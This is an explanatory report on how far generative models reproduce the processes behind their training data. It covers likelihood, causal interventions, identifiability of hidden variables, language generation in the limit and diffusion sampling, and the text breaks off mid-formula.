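# Generative models as simulators: how far they reproduce the processes behind their training data

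## What generative models, data-generating processes and simulators are

A generative model is a machine-learning system that learns from examples and produces new ones of the same kind. The examples can be text, images, video or weather maps. Chatbots and image generators are the best-known generative models, but scientists also use them to make forecasts and to produce artificial data for training other programs.

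Statisticians call whatever produced a data set its data-generating process. For text, this includes people writing the sentences. For holiday photographs, it includes the light that reached the camera, how the camera recorded it, and tourists' choices about which pictures to keep and upload. In laboratory studies, the process is often a short program that the researcher wrote, so researchers can inspect every detail of it.

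A good model's outputs resemble those of the process that produced its training data, often closely enough to fool people. Some researchers infer that the model must contain something like the process itself, such as the physics behind a video or the thinking behind a sentence. Others regard the resemblance as shallow. The two groups disagree partly because "reproducing the process" can mean several things, and people often treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

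### Learning a distribution and drawing from it

A probability distribution over images gives the probability of each possible image. Nobody could list all these probabilities, but a neural network can encode an approximation of the distribution in its weights. *From Hallucination to Reliability* (2025), a philosophical study of generative AI in science, defines a generative AI model as one that produces complex data by sampling from a distribution learned from training data, and that generalises beyond the exact items in that data. Sampling means drawing outputs at random according to their learned probabilities, so one prompt can yield many different pictures. The generalisation requirement excludes programs that only store and replay their examples. Classical statistics also has generative models, such as the Poisson process, which describes random arrivals at some average rate. In these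 models, the statistician chooses the form of the distribution beforehand and uses the data only to estimate a parameter or two. A neural network starts with no such fixed form, so it can learn complicated, idiosyncratic structure that nobody has written down.

Two methods account for most current systems. An autoregressive model, the usual kind for text, generates one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, sampling each from a probability distribution that depends on all the previous tokens. A diffusion model, the usual kind for images and video, starts from random noise and removes it step by step. It learns to do this in training by predicting the noise added to real examples. Members of the team behind Sora, OpenAI's video generator, describe diffusion in much the same way in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*. A diffusion model might compute where the sun is and which way the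 shadows fall as it removes the noise, even though real landscapes don't form by noise removal.

A generative model also has to reproduce more than the correlations in its data. For example, if data points (x, y) are spread evenly around the circle x² + y² = 1, their mean is the centre of the circle, x and y each have variance 1/2 by symmetry, and their covariance is zero. A Gaussian, the two-dimensional bell curve, with the same means, variances and covariance matches every correlation in the data, but most of its samples don't fall near the circle. The probability that a sample falls within a distance r of the centre is 1 − e^(−r²), so about 22% of samples fall within 0.5 of the centre, where there are no data. About 10% fall more than 1.5 from the centre, and only about 15% fall within 0.1 of the circle.

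The Gaussian fails here because x and y have zero correlation, so it treats them as independent, even though x determines everything about y except its sign. A program that draws a random angle θ and returns (cos θ, sin θ) reproduces the distribution exactly, but correlations alone can't distinguish its output from the Gaussian's.

No Gaussian is ring-shaped, so the Gaussian could not have done better. A neural network can represent a ring, but given a thousand points from the circle, it could also represent a thousand tiny spikes with nothing between them, or a ring with a gap where the sample happened to be thin. All of these agree with the training points and differ only in what else they produce. Which one the network learns depends on its inductive bias, meaning the kind of solution a learning method tends to produce when the data allow several. The network's design and the details of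 its training both contribute to that bias. Good samples from a network are therefore evidence about the data and the learning method together, and separating their contributions takes extra work.

### States, rules and interventions

A simulator has more explicit parts. *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (Brodjian, Hobley and Perona, 2026) describes it as a system that holds a state, advances that state by a rule and renders it into observations. The state consists of the variables that, together with the rule, determine what happens next. In Rayworld, the paper's artificial environment, two discs drift across a flat field of view at constant velocity. The state consists of two position coordinates and two velocity coordinates for each disc, eight numbers in all. The rule adds each velocity to the matching position. To render a frame, the program casts a fan of rays from an observer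 and records, for each ray, the brightness of the nearest disc it hits. The observer never sees distance directly, but a far disc covers fewer rays than a near one. A single frame therefore contains less information than the state, and a predictor that has only the frames must infer what is missing.

A Rayworld user can move a disc by typing in new coordinates, and the next frame will reflect the change. A generative model has no built-in way to set the state of the environment, as Brodjian and colleagues point out, so an engineer who wants one must find or build it. But given a view of half a room, a generative model can produce a plausible other half, which a conventional simulator cannot do unless somebody has specified the furniture.

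Setting a variable from outside is an intervention, which differs from observing the value the variable happens to take. For example, seeing a barometer's needle fall is a reason to expect rain, but pushing the needle down by hand is not. The first case calls for the probability of rain *given* a low reading, and the second for the probability of rain when a person *makes* the reading low. Training on recorded data bears directly on only the first probability. Prompting a model does not automatically supply the second, because the model treats the prompt as observed text and continues it accordingly. However, a language model may also have learned from its training text what happens when people tamper with barometers.

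Many researchers use "world model" to mean whatever a system would need to handle interventions. However, *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by a team at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, reports no consensus on what such a model is or what it should predict. The team credits the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li with the most influential attempt to sort the field, into renderers that generate pixels, simulators that predict changes of state, and planners that propose actions. They object that this classifies outputs and leaves open what the internal model is. They also insist that a useful world model must predict how the environment changes under intervention as well as how observations vary together. The most useful definition for studying what a generative model contains is a narrow one, which defines a world model as an internal representation of the state and rules of the process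 behind the data, used by the system to produce its outputs. A representation in the network that does not affect the output would not count.

### Three claims about a model and its process

With these terms in hand, it is possible to separate three claims that somebody might make about a generative model.

- Same outputs: the model's samples have the same probability distribution as the process's data.
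- Same responses: when somebody sets a variable from outside, the model's outputs change as the process's would.
- Same mechanism: the model's inner variables, and the dependencies among them, correspond to those of the process.

Two programs can generate the same distribution of points on the circle yet respond differently when a variable is fixed. The first draws x from the appropriate distribution and then tosses a coin to choose between the two values of y that put the point on the circle. The second draws y first and then tosses a coin for x. If we fix x at 0.6 inside each program, the first sets y to 0.8 or −0.8, and the point stays on the circle. The second has already drawn y, so its points scatter along the vertical line x = 0.6. Statisticians would say that the data do not identify the process, and a larger sample would not help.

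Two systems can give the same responses through different mechanisms. Craver (2006), in *When mechanistic models explain*, gives the example of the slide rule, which he describes as "two sticks marked with logarithmic scales". Each number is marked at a distance from the end of its stick proportional to its logarithm. Sliding one stick along the other adds two distances, and since log a + log b = log ab, the user can read off the product. If either factor changes, the answer changes correctly, to within the accuracy of the scale. Craver remarks that most humans multiply differently. They recall a memorised table and carry digits. The difference becomes visible when part of the mechanism is faulty. A child who has learned that 7 × 8 is 54 will also get 17 × 8 wrong but will get 6 × 9 right, a pattern of errors that a warped slide rule would not produce.

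Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, later turned this point into a requirement on models in neuroscience. They hold that a model explains a phenomenon, rather than redescribing it, only if its elements map plausibly onto elements of the mechanism that produces it. The full requirement, quoted by Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026) in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, has two parts. The model's variables must correspond to components, activities, properties or organisational features of the mechanism, and the dependencies among those variables must correspond to causal relations among the components. The slide rule fails both parts because its lengths don't correspond to anything in how a person does arithmetic.

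Ross (2015), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, criticises this requirement. She analyses a mathematical model that neuroscientists use to explain, and argues that the mechanist framework cannot accommodate it. If she is right, Kaplan and Craver's account of explanation is incomplete, but their two conditions still state clearly what it would take for a model to share a mechanism with its target, whether or not all explanation requires that. The conditions also need a stated level of detail. Zhao and colleagues note that an explanation need not go down to the atoms, and at the coarsest level ("takes two numbers, returns their product") the same description fits both the slide rule and the schoolchild. Anyone who claims that a language model works "the way people do" should therefore name the parts that are supposed to correspond.

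Craver argues that a model of the mechanism has practical value even when the outputs are already right. It shows when a familiar regularity would break, so it supports a wider range of predictions about what would happen if things were different. He cites experiments by Daniel Povinelli in which chimpanzees used a stick to push a peanut out of a clear tube with a trap in its floor. Three of the seven learned to insert the stick at the end farther from the peanut, which pushed the peanut away from the trap. When Povinelli turned the tube over, so that the trap was on top and harmless, they kept doing this. They seem to have learned a rule about sticks and peanuts that did not involve the trap, which their success on the original task could not have revealed.

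A model that matches a process's outputs may still respond differently to changes, so anyone who wants to rely on its responses has to test them or know something about the mechanism. Zhao and colleagues, who rate social simulations on a four-level scale of plausibility, go further and conclude that models that merely reproduce a phenomenon cannot be used to test counterfactual scenarios at all. This seems too strong. Craver himself allows that such models can typically be used to answer some counterfactual questions, and the slide rule can be used to answer many.

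### Simulating without replicating

This report tests the thesis that generative models simulate without replicating. They produce what the process would produce, and may respond correctly to some changes, but by a mechanism of their own. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, gives a version of this thesis in a conversation with James Manyika of Google, published in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026). He says that machine learning can yield phenomenological models, which are "not necessarily models that explain anything" but predict accurately and run much faster than traditional ones. He means this partly as praise, since scientists often need speed and accuracy. He has been more critical of Sora. VIVE, a maker of virtual-reality headsets, quotes him as arguing that generating realistic video is very different from causal prediction, because many videos are plausible and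 a generator needs to produce only one of them to succeed. That is a good reason not to be impressed by a single clip, but it is a weaker objection to a model whose samples match the whole distribution of what could happen next.

Some hope instead that a model must recover the process in order to predict well enough. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, gave the best-known version of this view in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Ilya Sutskever* (2023). He said that predicting the next token well means that you "understand the underlying reality that led to ...". He argued that the statistical regularities in text arise from people's thoughts, feelings and ideas, so a network must understand what it is about people that creates these regularities in order to compress them. He also concluded that such a network should be able to extrapolate, at least to a decent degree, to what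 a person of far greater ability than anyone in the data would do.

LeCun similarly once hoped that a system trained to predict video would come to understand that the world is three-dimensional and that objects move independently, and he recalls working on this for at least ten years. He still favours prediction, but objects that generative models must predict every detail of the input, including many that nothing in the input determines. Scientists instead choose a representation that leaves out the unpredictable details, and make their predictions in it. So he and Sutskever disagree more about what a system should have to predict than about whether prediction can lead to understanding.

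Sutskever's argument depends heavily on what "well enough" means. If it means predicting correctly under every possible intervention, then the model responds to interventions as the process does by definition, and the argument assumes a good part of what it was meant to show. If it means predicting correctly on more data of the same kind, the claim is substantive but requires a further premise, that the easiest way for a network to predict such data is to model the process that made them. That premise could hold for some processes and fail for others. Multiplication has at least one accurate shortcut that differs from the method people use, and the compression argument gives no general reason to think that text or video has none.

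## Why matching the data does not identify the process behind it

Sutskever's argument is about a network that predicts its data very well. Under the usual training objective, such a network ideally matches the probability distribution of the data, but many different processes can produce the same distribution.

### What maximum likelihood determines

Most generative models learn by maximum likelihood or something close to it. The likelihood of a data set under a model is the probability the model gives to those data, and training adjusts the network's weights to raise it. Programmers usually work with its logarithm, which turns a product of many small probabilities into a sum. For an autoregressive model, the log-likelihood of a sentence is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, so training a network to predict the next token is maximum likelihood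 training. The objective for diffusion models looks different, but the correct distribution is also its ideal solution.

Write p(x) for the probability that the process produces x, and q(x) for the probability that the model does. Over a very large sample, the average log-likelihood per example approaches Σ p(x) log q(x), which splits into two parts:

Σ p(x) log q(x) = −H(p) − D(p‖q), where D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x)/q(x)].

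H(p) is the entropy of the process, which measures its unpredictability and does not depend on the model. D(p‖q) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the model to the process, which is never negative and is zero only when q equals p everywhere. Maximising the likelihood therefore minimises the divergence, and a network with unlimited data, enough capacity and perfect training would reach q = p.

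The divergence, and therefore maximum likelihood, penalises a model more for leaving out real data than for producing nonsense. Suppose a model spends 10% of its probability on nonsense and divides the rest among real examples in the right proportions. Its divergence is log₂(1/0.9), about 0.15 bits per example. Now suppose it produces no nonsense but gives a tenth of the real data a combined probability of one in a million. The divergence is then about 1.5 bits, ten times as much, and it would be infinite if the model left that tenth out altogether.

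The formula does not depend on how the model computes q(x), so two programs with the same output distribution have the same divergence from the data, even if they work differently inside.

### Two coins

A pair of coins makes the same point as the two circle programs, with few enough numbers to check them all.

Suppose a data set contains millions of pairs (X, Y), where X and Y are each either 1 or 0. In process A, X is a fair coin, and Y copies it 90% of the time and takes the opposite value otherwise. In process B, Y is the fair coin, and X copies it 90% of the time. Under A, (1, 1) and (0, 0) each have probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have probability 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The same arithmetic gives the same four probabilities for B.

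A third process, C, fits as well. A hidden fair coin sets both X and Y, and each independently copies it correctly about 94.7% of the time. X and Y agree when both copy correctly or both fail, which happens 90% of the time. A model with the right table has an average log-loss of about 1.47 bits per pair whichever process made the data. Setting each coin by hand in turn distinguishes the three processes, which more data of the same kind cannot do.

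| Process | Chance that Y = 1 after somebody sets X to 1 | Chance that X = 1 after somebody sets Y to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A: Y copies X | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| B: X copies Y | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| C: both copy a hidden coin | 0.5 | 0.5 |

An autoregressive model trained on these pairs, written in the order X then Y, learns that X is 1 half the time and that Y matches X 90% of the time. It generates X first and then Y, as A does, even if B produced the data. If a user supplies X = 1 as a prompt, the model will produce Y = 1 with probability 0.9. Under all three processes, this is the correct probability that Y = 1 when X is observed to be 1. It is also the correct probability when someone sets X to 1, but only under A. The order in which a model generates variables usually depends on the file format, and if the engineer had written Y before X, the model would have resembled B.

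Some questions remain open even after every possible experiment on X. For example, process A could be built in two ways. In the first, a single random event decides whether the machine copies X or reverses it, with a 10% chance of reversing. In the second, the machine prepares an answer for each value of X before X arrives, and each answer has an independent 10% chance of being wrong. Setting X gives the same distribution of Y in both machines. But suppose X and Y were both 1, and we want to know what Y would have been if X had been 0. The first machine must have been copying X, so Y would certainly have been 0. In the second, Y would have been 0 with probability 0.9, because the answer prepared for X = 0 could have been wrong.

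The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted questions about a process into three levels: what we observe, what happens when we intervene, and what would have happened in a particular case had something been different. Elias Bareinboim and colleagues proved the causal hierarchy theorem: for almost every causal model, complete knowledge at one level leaves some questions at the levels above it undetermined. The exceptions form a set of measure zero, so a causal model picked at random from a continuous range would practically never be one of them.

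Causal inference from data is still possible under the theorem, but it requires extra knowledge. If we already know that X comes before Y and that nothing influences both, the table gives 0.9 for the effect of setting X to 1. The extra knowledge could also come from richer data, such as a third column recording when somebody set a coin by hand. Ordinary text contains many reports of such interventions, and a system that learns by acting and observing the consequences produces its own interventional data. The theorem does not rule out a model learning from either source.

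### Hidden variables

The data in the coin example contain both X and Y, but often the variables of interest do not appear in the data at all. For example, a photograph is a grid of pixel values, none of which gives the position of the lamp.

Independent component analysis is a family of methods for recovering hidden sources from their mixtures, such as individual voices from the recordings of several microphones in one room. When the mixing is linear, so that each microphone records a weighted sum of the voices, the methods can generally recover the voices if at most one of them has a bell-curve distribution. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that recovery fails when the mixing can be any nonlinear function. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025), in *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, use a later version of this result to explain why data alone are not enough to identify the variables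 that generated them.

Suppose a program draws two independent numbers from the standard bell curve, u for a ball's position and v for its size, and renders a picture. The numbers s = (u + v)/√2 and d = (u − v)/√2 are also independent and follow the same curve, because a standard two-dimensional bell curve looks the same after any rotation. A second program can therefore draw s and d and turn them directly into pixels, using a function that combines the rotation with the rendering, and produce the same pictures with the same frequencies. But increasing s alone in the second program makes the ball move and grow at the same time, and no single variable in that program stands for size.

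The general proof adds one step, an invertible transformation of the hidden variables into independent bell-curve variables. Such a transformation exists for any set of continuous hidden variables, however they depend on one another. We transform the true variables, rotate them, and undo the transformation. The resulting variables have exactly the same distribution as the true ones and explain the observations equally well. Because there are infinitely many rotations, there are infinitely many alternative sets of hidden variables, and only some of them meet Kaplan and Craver's requirement that a model's variables correspond to parts of the mechanism.

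### When a bias towards simple functions helps

Zhang and colleagues accept this result but argue that it does not account for the effect of training. Two solutions that fit the data equally well can still be different functions, and neural networks tend to learn simple ones. If the true variables allow simpler solutions than the alternatives do, that tendency might recover them.

To prove this, they need a measure of simplicity. They treat every variable as a string of bits, as computers do, and give each bit the value 1 or −1. Any function of these bits can be written as a sum of products of them, and its degree is the largest number of different bits multiplied together in any term. Copying a bit a has degree 1. Checking whether two bits a and b agree has degree 2, because the answer is their product ab. For a solution that works in stages, they add the degrees of its stages.

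When a network has only one prediction task, working out the hidden variables first has no advantage, because computing the answer directly from the input never has a higher total degree. With many tasks, the network can use one representation of the hidden variables for all of them, which lowers the total degree once the combined saving exceeds d², where d is the number of hidden bits. Zhang and colleagues point out that next-token prediction amounts to a very large number of tasks.

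This shows why a network might learn some shared representation, but not which one. Suppose the true hidden bits are a and b, each either +1 or −1. A rival representation that stores a and ab loses no information, since multiplying the two gives b. Reporting b has degree 1 in the true bits and degree 2 in the rival representation, and the degrees are reversed for reporting ab. Zhang and colleagues prove that if all tasks are equally likely, these advantages cancel for every rival representation. But if tasks that are simple in the true bits appear more often than that, the true bits give a lower total degree. In the limit of infinitely many tasks, the solution with the lowest total degree then recovers every hidden bit, up to order and sign.

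The conditions for this theorem are demanding. The observations must completely determine the hidden bits. A single frame of Rayworld, for instance, does not determine the discs' velocities. Every combination of hidden bits must occur. Tasks of every degree must have some chance of appearing, though Zhang and colleagues conjecture that many settings do not need tasks of degree 1. Training must find the solution of lowest total degree. The network's architecture and the tasks must also share roughly the same measure of simplicity, since otherwise the simplest solution for the network can scramble the variables.

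The theorem's most important condition is that most tasks are simple in terms of the true variables. Without it, the theorem does not show that simplicity leads to the truth. The condition is a reasonable guess for a lot of text, since people talk about the ball's size and hardly ever about its size plus its position. It is harder to assess for pixels. The result also covers only the variables and not the causal relations among them, so recovering both coins perfectly would still not show which one copies the other. Zhang and colleagues leave those relations for future work.

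Where the conditions hold, recovering the hidden variables can greatly reduce errors on data distributed differently from the training data. Zhang and colleagues consider training data in which no example has more than a set number of hidden bits equal to −1, and test data in which all combinations are equally likely. For certain tasks, the solution built on the hidden bits makes no errors, while every direct solution of lowest degree fits the training data perfectly but has a mean squared error above 1 on the test data. Always answering 0 would do better than these direct solutions, because the correct answers are all 1 or −1.

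Their experiments test the point about architecture on a small scale. A standard network built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, computes a function made of straight pieces. It can follow the curve x² closely within the training range, but it continues in a straight line beyond it. Replacing half of these units with ones that copy or square their input improved extrapolation considerably. A similar change to a transformer (the architecture behind most language models) reduced its errors in predicting thrown and colliding objects with unfamiliar speeds and sizes. Both versions had almost no error on the training data but had different inductive biases, so the theory would predict this difference in extrapolation.

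### Scoring, sampling and naming the source

So far "learning the distribution" has covered both scoring examples and sampling them. Kearns, Mansour and colleagues (1994), in *On the Learnability of Discrete Distributions*, separated these abilities by defining two things a learner might produce: an evaluator, which takes an example and returns its probability, and a generator, which takes random bits and returns an example.

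*If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?* (2025) explains that, with unlimited computing time, an evaluator can be used to generate examples and a generator can be used to score them. Standard methods such as rejection sampling can turn an evaluator into a sampler. In rejection sampling, a program proposes examples at random and keeps each with a chance proportional to its probability. Scoring an example with a generator involves running the generator on every possible string of random bits and counting how often the example comes up.

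The probability of a generator's output depends on how many of the possible inputs produce it, and these can be hard to count even when the generator runs quickly. Suppose a generator reads three random bits and outputs two, the first being "bit 1 or bit 2" and the second "bit 2 or bit 3". Five of the eight possible inputs produce (1, 1), so its probability is 5/8. With 300 random bits, there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ inputs to check. Kearns and colleagues showed that, given a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can compute the output probabilities for circuits of this kind, in which every output bit is the OR of a few random bits.

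Naor's *Evaluation May Be Easier Than Generation* describes the reverse case, a class of distributions for which a learner can efficiently find an evaluator but finding a generator is hard. Autoregressive models avoid the difficulty because they build each example from a chain of explicit probabilities, so the same network can score a sentence and write one. This is a feature of their design, and in general, fluent samples from a system are no evidence that it can tell probable examples from improbable ones.

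Identifying the source of the data is a further task, whose theory goes back to Mark Gold in 1967 and Dana Angluin in 1980. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) restates it as a game. A "language" here is any set of strings, such as all the sentences a grammar allows. The learner has a list of candidate languages and can check whether a string belongs to any of them. An opponent secretly picks one candidate as the target and reveals only strings from that language, one at a time. The strings can come in any order, with repeats, but each must eventually appear. After each string, the learner guesses which candidate is the target, and the opponent never says whether the guess is right. The learner identifies the target "in the limit" if, from some point on, all its guesses are right.

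Gold proved that no learner can identify every language from example strings alone, even when the candidates are limited to the regular languages, which are among the simplest that computer scientists study. Angluin worked out exactly which collections of languages can be identified this way, and few interesting ones can.

### Generating without identifying

Kleinberg and Mullainathan kept the game but changed the learner's task from naming the target language to outputting strings from it that the opponent has not yet revealed. The learner succeeds if, from some point on, every output meets this condition. They proved that a single algorithm succeeds for every countable collection of infinite languages, meaning every collection whose members can be put in a numbered list. The proof does not assume that the strings follow any probability distribution.

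The contrast is easiest to see with numbers instead of strings. Suppose the target set contains either every natural number or all but one, and the learner does not know which number might be missing.

No learner can always identify the target. The argument adapts one that Kleinberg and Mullainathan give for a different collection. The opponent first reveals 2, 3, 4 and so on, holding back 1. A learner that always succeeds must at some point guess "everything except 1", because that may be the target. The opponent then reveals 1 and holds back the smallest number not yet shown, while continuing with larger ones. The learner must eventually guess that this number is the missing one, and then the opponent reveals it too. If this continues forever, the opponent reveals every number, so the target is the full set, but the learner has guessed wrong in every round and never settles.

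Generating from the same target is trivial. The learner always outputs a number one larger than any it has seen or output before. Suppose the missing number is 7 and the opponent counts upwards. The learner outputs 2 after seeing 1, 3 after seeing 2, and so on until it outputs 7 after seeing 6, which is wrong. The opponent then reveals 8 and the learner outputs 9. Because its outputs always increase, it can output the missing number at most once. It may never determine whether it made that mistake or whether any number was missing.

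So a system can eventually produce only valid new examples, for any target in the collection, without knowing which target it faces. This separates generation from identification more strongly than the coin example does. The two coin processes shared a distribution, so no data could tell them apart. Here the candidate sets differ and the opponent eventually reveals every member of the target, but the learner still fails to identify it.

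### Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm

In the general case, a learner can fail if it works down the list of candidates, generating from each until an example rules it out, because no example ever rules out a candidate that contains the whole target and more. If the list starts with "all numbers" and the target is the multiples of 4, every example is consistent with "all numbers", and the learner will go on producing odd numbers forever.

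Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm therefore favours small candidates. They call a candidate consistent if it contains every example so far, and critical if it is consistent and lies inside every consistent candidate earlier in the list. Each critical candidate thus lies inside the previous one. At step t, the algorithm takes the last critical candidate among the first t in the list and outputs a string from it that has not yet appeared.

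Suppose candidate n is the set of multiples of n, the target is the multiples of 4, and the opponent reveals 8, 16, 4 and 12.

1. After 8, the algorithm considers only "all numbers" and outputs 1, which is wrong.
2. After 16, the multiples of 2 are also consistent and lie inside "all numbers". The algorithm outputs 2, which is also wrong.
3. After 4, the new candidate is the multiples of 3, which the examples rule out. The algorithm stays with the even numbers and, if we tell it not to repeat itself, outputs 6. This is its last mistake.
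4. After 12, the multiples of 4 are consistent and lie inside every earlier surviving candidate. The algorithm outputs 20.

Every later output is right, since having seen 4, the algorithm can never move on to the multiples of 8 or of anything larger.

The general proof works the same way. Say the target is number z in the list. Each earlier candidate that does not contain the whole target lacks at least one of the target's strings. There are finitely many such candidates, so after finitely many steps the opponent has revealed a missing string for each and ruled them all out. The remaining earlier candidates all contain the target, so the target is critical from then on. Once t has also reached z, the last critical candidate is either the target or a subset of it. Its strings are valid in both cases, so the algorithm does not have to determine which one applies.

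No program can directly check whether one infinite set lies inside another, so the algorithm compares only the strings up to some cutoff and raises the cutoff as it searches for something to output. A candidate that looked critical may no longer look critical at a higher cutoff, but this can happen at most t − 1 times in step t, so the search always ends.

The algorithm also depends on its full record of past examples. However, *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* (Kleinberg, Saberi and colleagues, 2026) presents a version that keeps none of them, under a mild limit on repetition.

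### Validity and breadth

In the example with multiples, the chain of critical candidates ends at the target, but in other collections it continues past the target into ever smaller sets that contain all the examples so far and little else. The algorithm keeps moving down this chain, so it produces valid strings from an ever narrower part of the language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare this narrowing to mode collapse, in which an image generator produces only a few kinds of picture. They compare the algorithm's early mistakes to hallucination, because those outputs fit some language consistent with the examples but not the real one. They ask whether a learner must give up breadth to guarantee validity.

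The number game has the same weakness. An opponent can alternate between revealing an enormous number and filling in a small one. The learner's rule then produces only numbers just above the enormous ones, and those numbers make up a vanishing share of the whole set.

In the number game, no learner can achieve complete breadth. If its range of possible outputs eventually matched the target exactly, anyone could identify the target from that range, which is known to be impossible. Moses Charikar and Chirag Pabbaraju established a general limit of this kind in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024). For some collections, no algorithm can produce all the rest of the target if the opponent stops revealing strings at any finite time. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) finds similar limits when the examples are drawn at random from a distribution, so the difficulty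 does not come only from an opponent's choice of order.

Partial breadth, however, can be guaranteed. Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration*, measure it by density. They list the target's strings in a fixed order, find the fraction of the first N that the learner ever outputs, and take the lowest level to which this fraction keeps returning as N grows. The original algorithm has density zero on some collections. Kleinberg and Wei construct one that always achieves at least 1/2. No algorithm can guarantee more, because the opponent can reveal about half the strings before the learner can output them.

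Their result extends to opponents who never reveal part of the language. If the revealed part has density α, a learner can still guarantee a density of α/2. Their example uses the "all numbers except one" collection. Suppose the missing number is odd and the opponent shows only even numbers. The learner can no longer reliably name even a candidate that lies inside the target, because every candidate except the true one contains the missing number, and the examples don't reveal which odd number is missing. It can still eventually generate only valid numbers by always choosing a higher number than before.

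An average can still hide large gaps. Removing a run of k + 1 natural numbers starting at 2ᵏ, for every k, takes out only 230 numbers up to about a million. The remaining set has density 1, but its gaps grow without limit. Kleinberg and Wei (2026) show in *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* that for some collections, every learner that eventually stops making mistakes must leave arbitrarily large regions of the target nearly empty. They have in mind language models, which represent related texts as nearby points in space, so such a region could be a whole subject that the model hardly ever writes about.

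This trade-off changes if the learner may keep making mistakes at a rate that falls towards zero. For example, a learner that errs at outputs number 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on never stops making mistakes, but it makes only 19 in its first million outputs. *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations* (Strauss, Butoi and Cotterell, 2026) proves that allowing such errors can greatly increase coverage when the opponent withholds most of the language. In the most extreme case, coverage approaches 100%, whereas the guarantee for learners that must eventually stop erring approaches zero. This may be the more relevant comparison for real systems. Maximum likelihood, as the earlier calculation showed, penalises omissions more than inventions, so one would expect an imperfect model trained that way to have broad coverage but produce some invalid output.

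### How many examples generation needs

"From some point on" could mean after ten examples or after more than anyone could collect. For a finite collection of candidate languages, Kleinberg and Mullainathan show that generation, unlike identification, has a fixed bound on the number of examples needed. Suppose two candidates have exactly 1,000 strings in common. If an opponent reveals those 1,000 first, the learner has no safe output, because any new string belongs to at most one of the two languages. The next new example rules out one of them, so 1,001 different examples are always enough. In general, the bound is one more than the size of the largest finite overlap among any group of candidates.

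In *Language Generation in the Limit* (2026), which shares its main title with Kleinberg and Mullainathan's paper, Arenas, Barceló and colleagues study how large these overlaps can be. For context-free languages, which describe the syntax of most programming languages, no algorithm can compute how many examples are enough, even with only two candidates. From any program, they build two grammars whose shared strings are records of the program's complete run. If the program halts after t steps, the grammars share exactly 2ᵗ strings. A computable bound on the overlap would let us calculate how long to wait before concluding that the program will never halt, but Turing proved that no general method can decide whether a program halts.

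Regular languages have a computable bound, but it is very large. For four candidates over a two-letter alphabet, each recognisable by a machine with ten states, the bound is 2 to the power 10,000, and Arenas and colleagues prove that the worst cases grow at this double-exponential rate. Those cases assume an opponent who chooses awkward languages, which is a poor model of ordinary English. Still, the general theorem alone cannot explain why language models succeed with the amounts of text they have.

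Generating valid strings is harder when the learner must continue a prompt. Kleinberg and Mullainathan extend their theorem to this case, provided that every candidate language contains arbitrarily long continuations of the prompt, but the fixed bound for finite collections no longer holds. In their example, both candidate languages contain every string that begins with "a". One also contains the odd-length strings beginning with "b", and the other the even-length ones. An opponent can show a million strings that begin with "a" and then ask for a continuation of "b", and the learner can only guess whether the full string should have odd or even length. Without prompts, it could generate only strings that begin with "a" and never make a mistake, and nobody could tell from its output that it didn't know which language was the right one.

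### What the theory leaves out

In these theorems, a string is valid if it belongs to the language, and there are no degrees of validity. A language model also has to get frequencies right, producing common phrases more often than rare ones, but the number game has no such requirement. Validity is also unrelated to truth. If the language is the set of grammatical English sentences, a learner that produces only false but grammatical sentences succeeds completely.

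The learner in Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem also starts with a numbered list of candidate languages that is certain to include the target, and it can check whether a string belongs to any of them. Nobody has such a list for English, let alone for photographs. A neural network has its inductive bias instead, and it learns differently from their algorithm. Their theorem shows that successful generation does not require identification, but it leaves open whether a particular network, trained on a particular body of text, has identified something about its source anyway. Zhang and colleagues' theorem describes one set of conditions under which it could.

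The likelihood result is an idealisation too, because it assumes unlimited data. Real training sets are finite, and the distribution that maximises the likelihood of a finite set gives each training example its observed frequency and everything else zero probability. A model that reached this optimum would only replay its training set, like the thousand tiny spikes on the circle. So when a network produces something new, the explanation must be whatever stopped it from reaching the optimum, such as its architecture, its training method or when training ended, rather than the likelihood objective.

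## How image generators produce images that are not in the training set

A diffusion model that fitted its training images perfectly could return only those images. A short formula describes this perfect fit, so researchers can compare a trained network with it to look for what lets the network produce new images.

### Training and sampling

A diffusion model removes noise by repeatedly estimating what the picture looked like without it. To train the model, a program takes a training image x, chooses a noise level σ, and adds to each pixel a random number drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The network receives the noisy image y and returns f(y), an estimate of the clean image. Training lowers the average of ‖x − f(y)‖², the squared difference between the original and the estimate, summed over all pixels. Many systems predict the noise instead, which is equivalent because subtracting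 the noise from y gives x.

The guess with the lowest average error is the mean of all the clean images that could have led to the noisy image y, each weighted by its probability given y. When the noise is heavy, many images are plausible and their mean is blurry, but as the noise decreases, only images very close to y carry much weight.

A simple version of sampling has four steps:

1. Fill the image with noise at the highest level.
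2. Run the network to get a guess at the clean image.
3. Move the image part of the way towards the guess. If the next noise level is half the current one, move it halfway.
4. Repeat from step 2 at the next level, until σ reaches zero.

In this version, the starting noise and the network together determine the final image, so researchers can compare two models by giving both the same noise. Other versions add a little fresh noise at each step.

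Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, set out why this works. If f is the best possible denoiser, then

∇ log p_σ(y) = (f(y) − y)/σ²,

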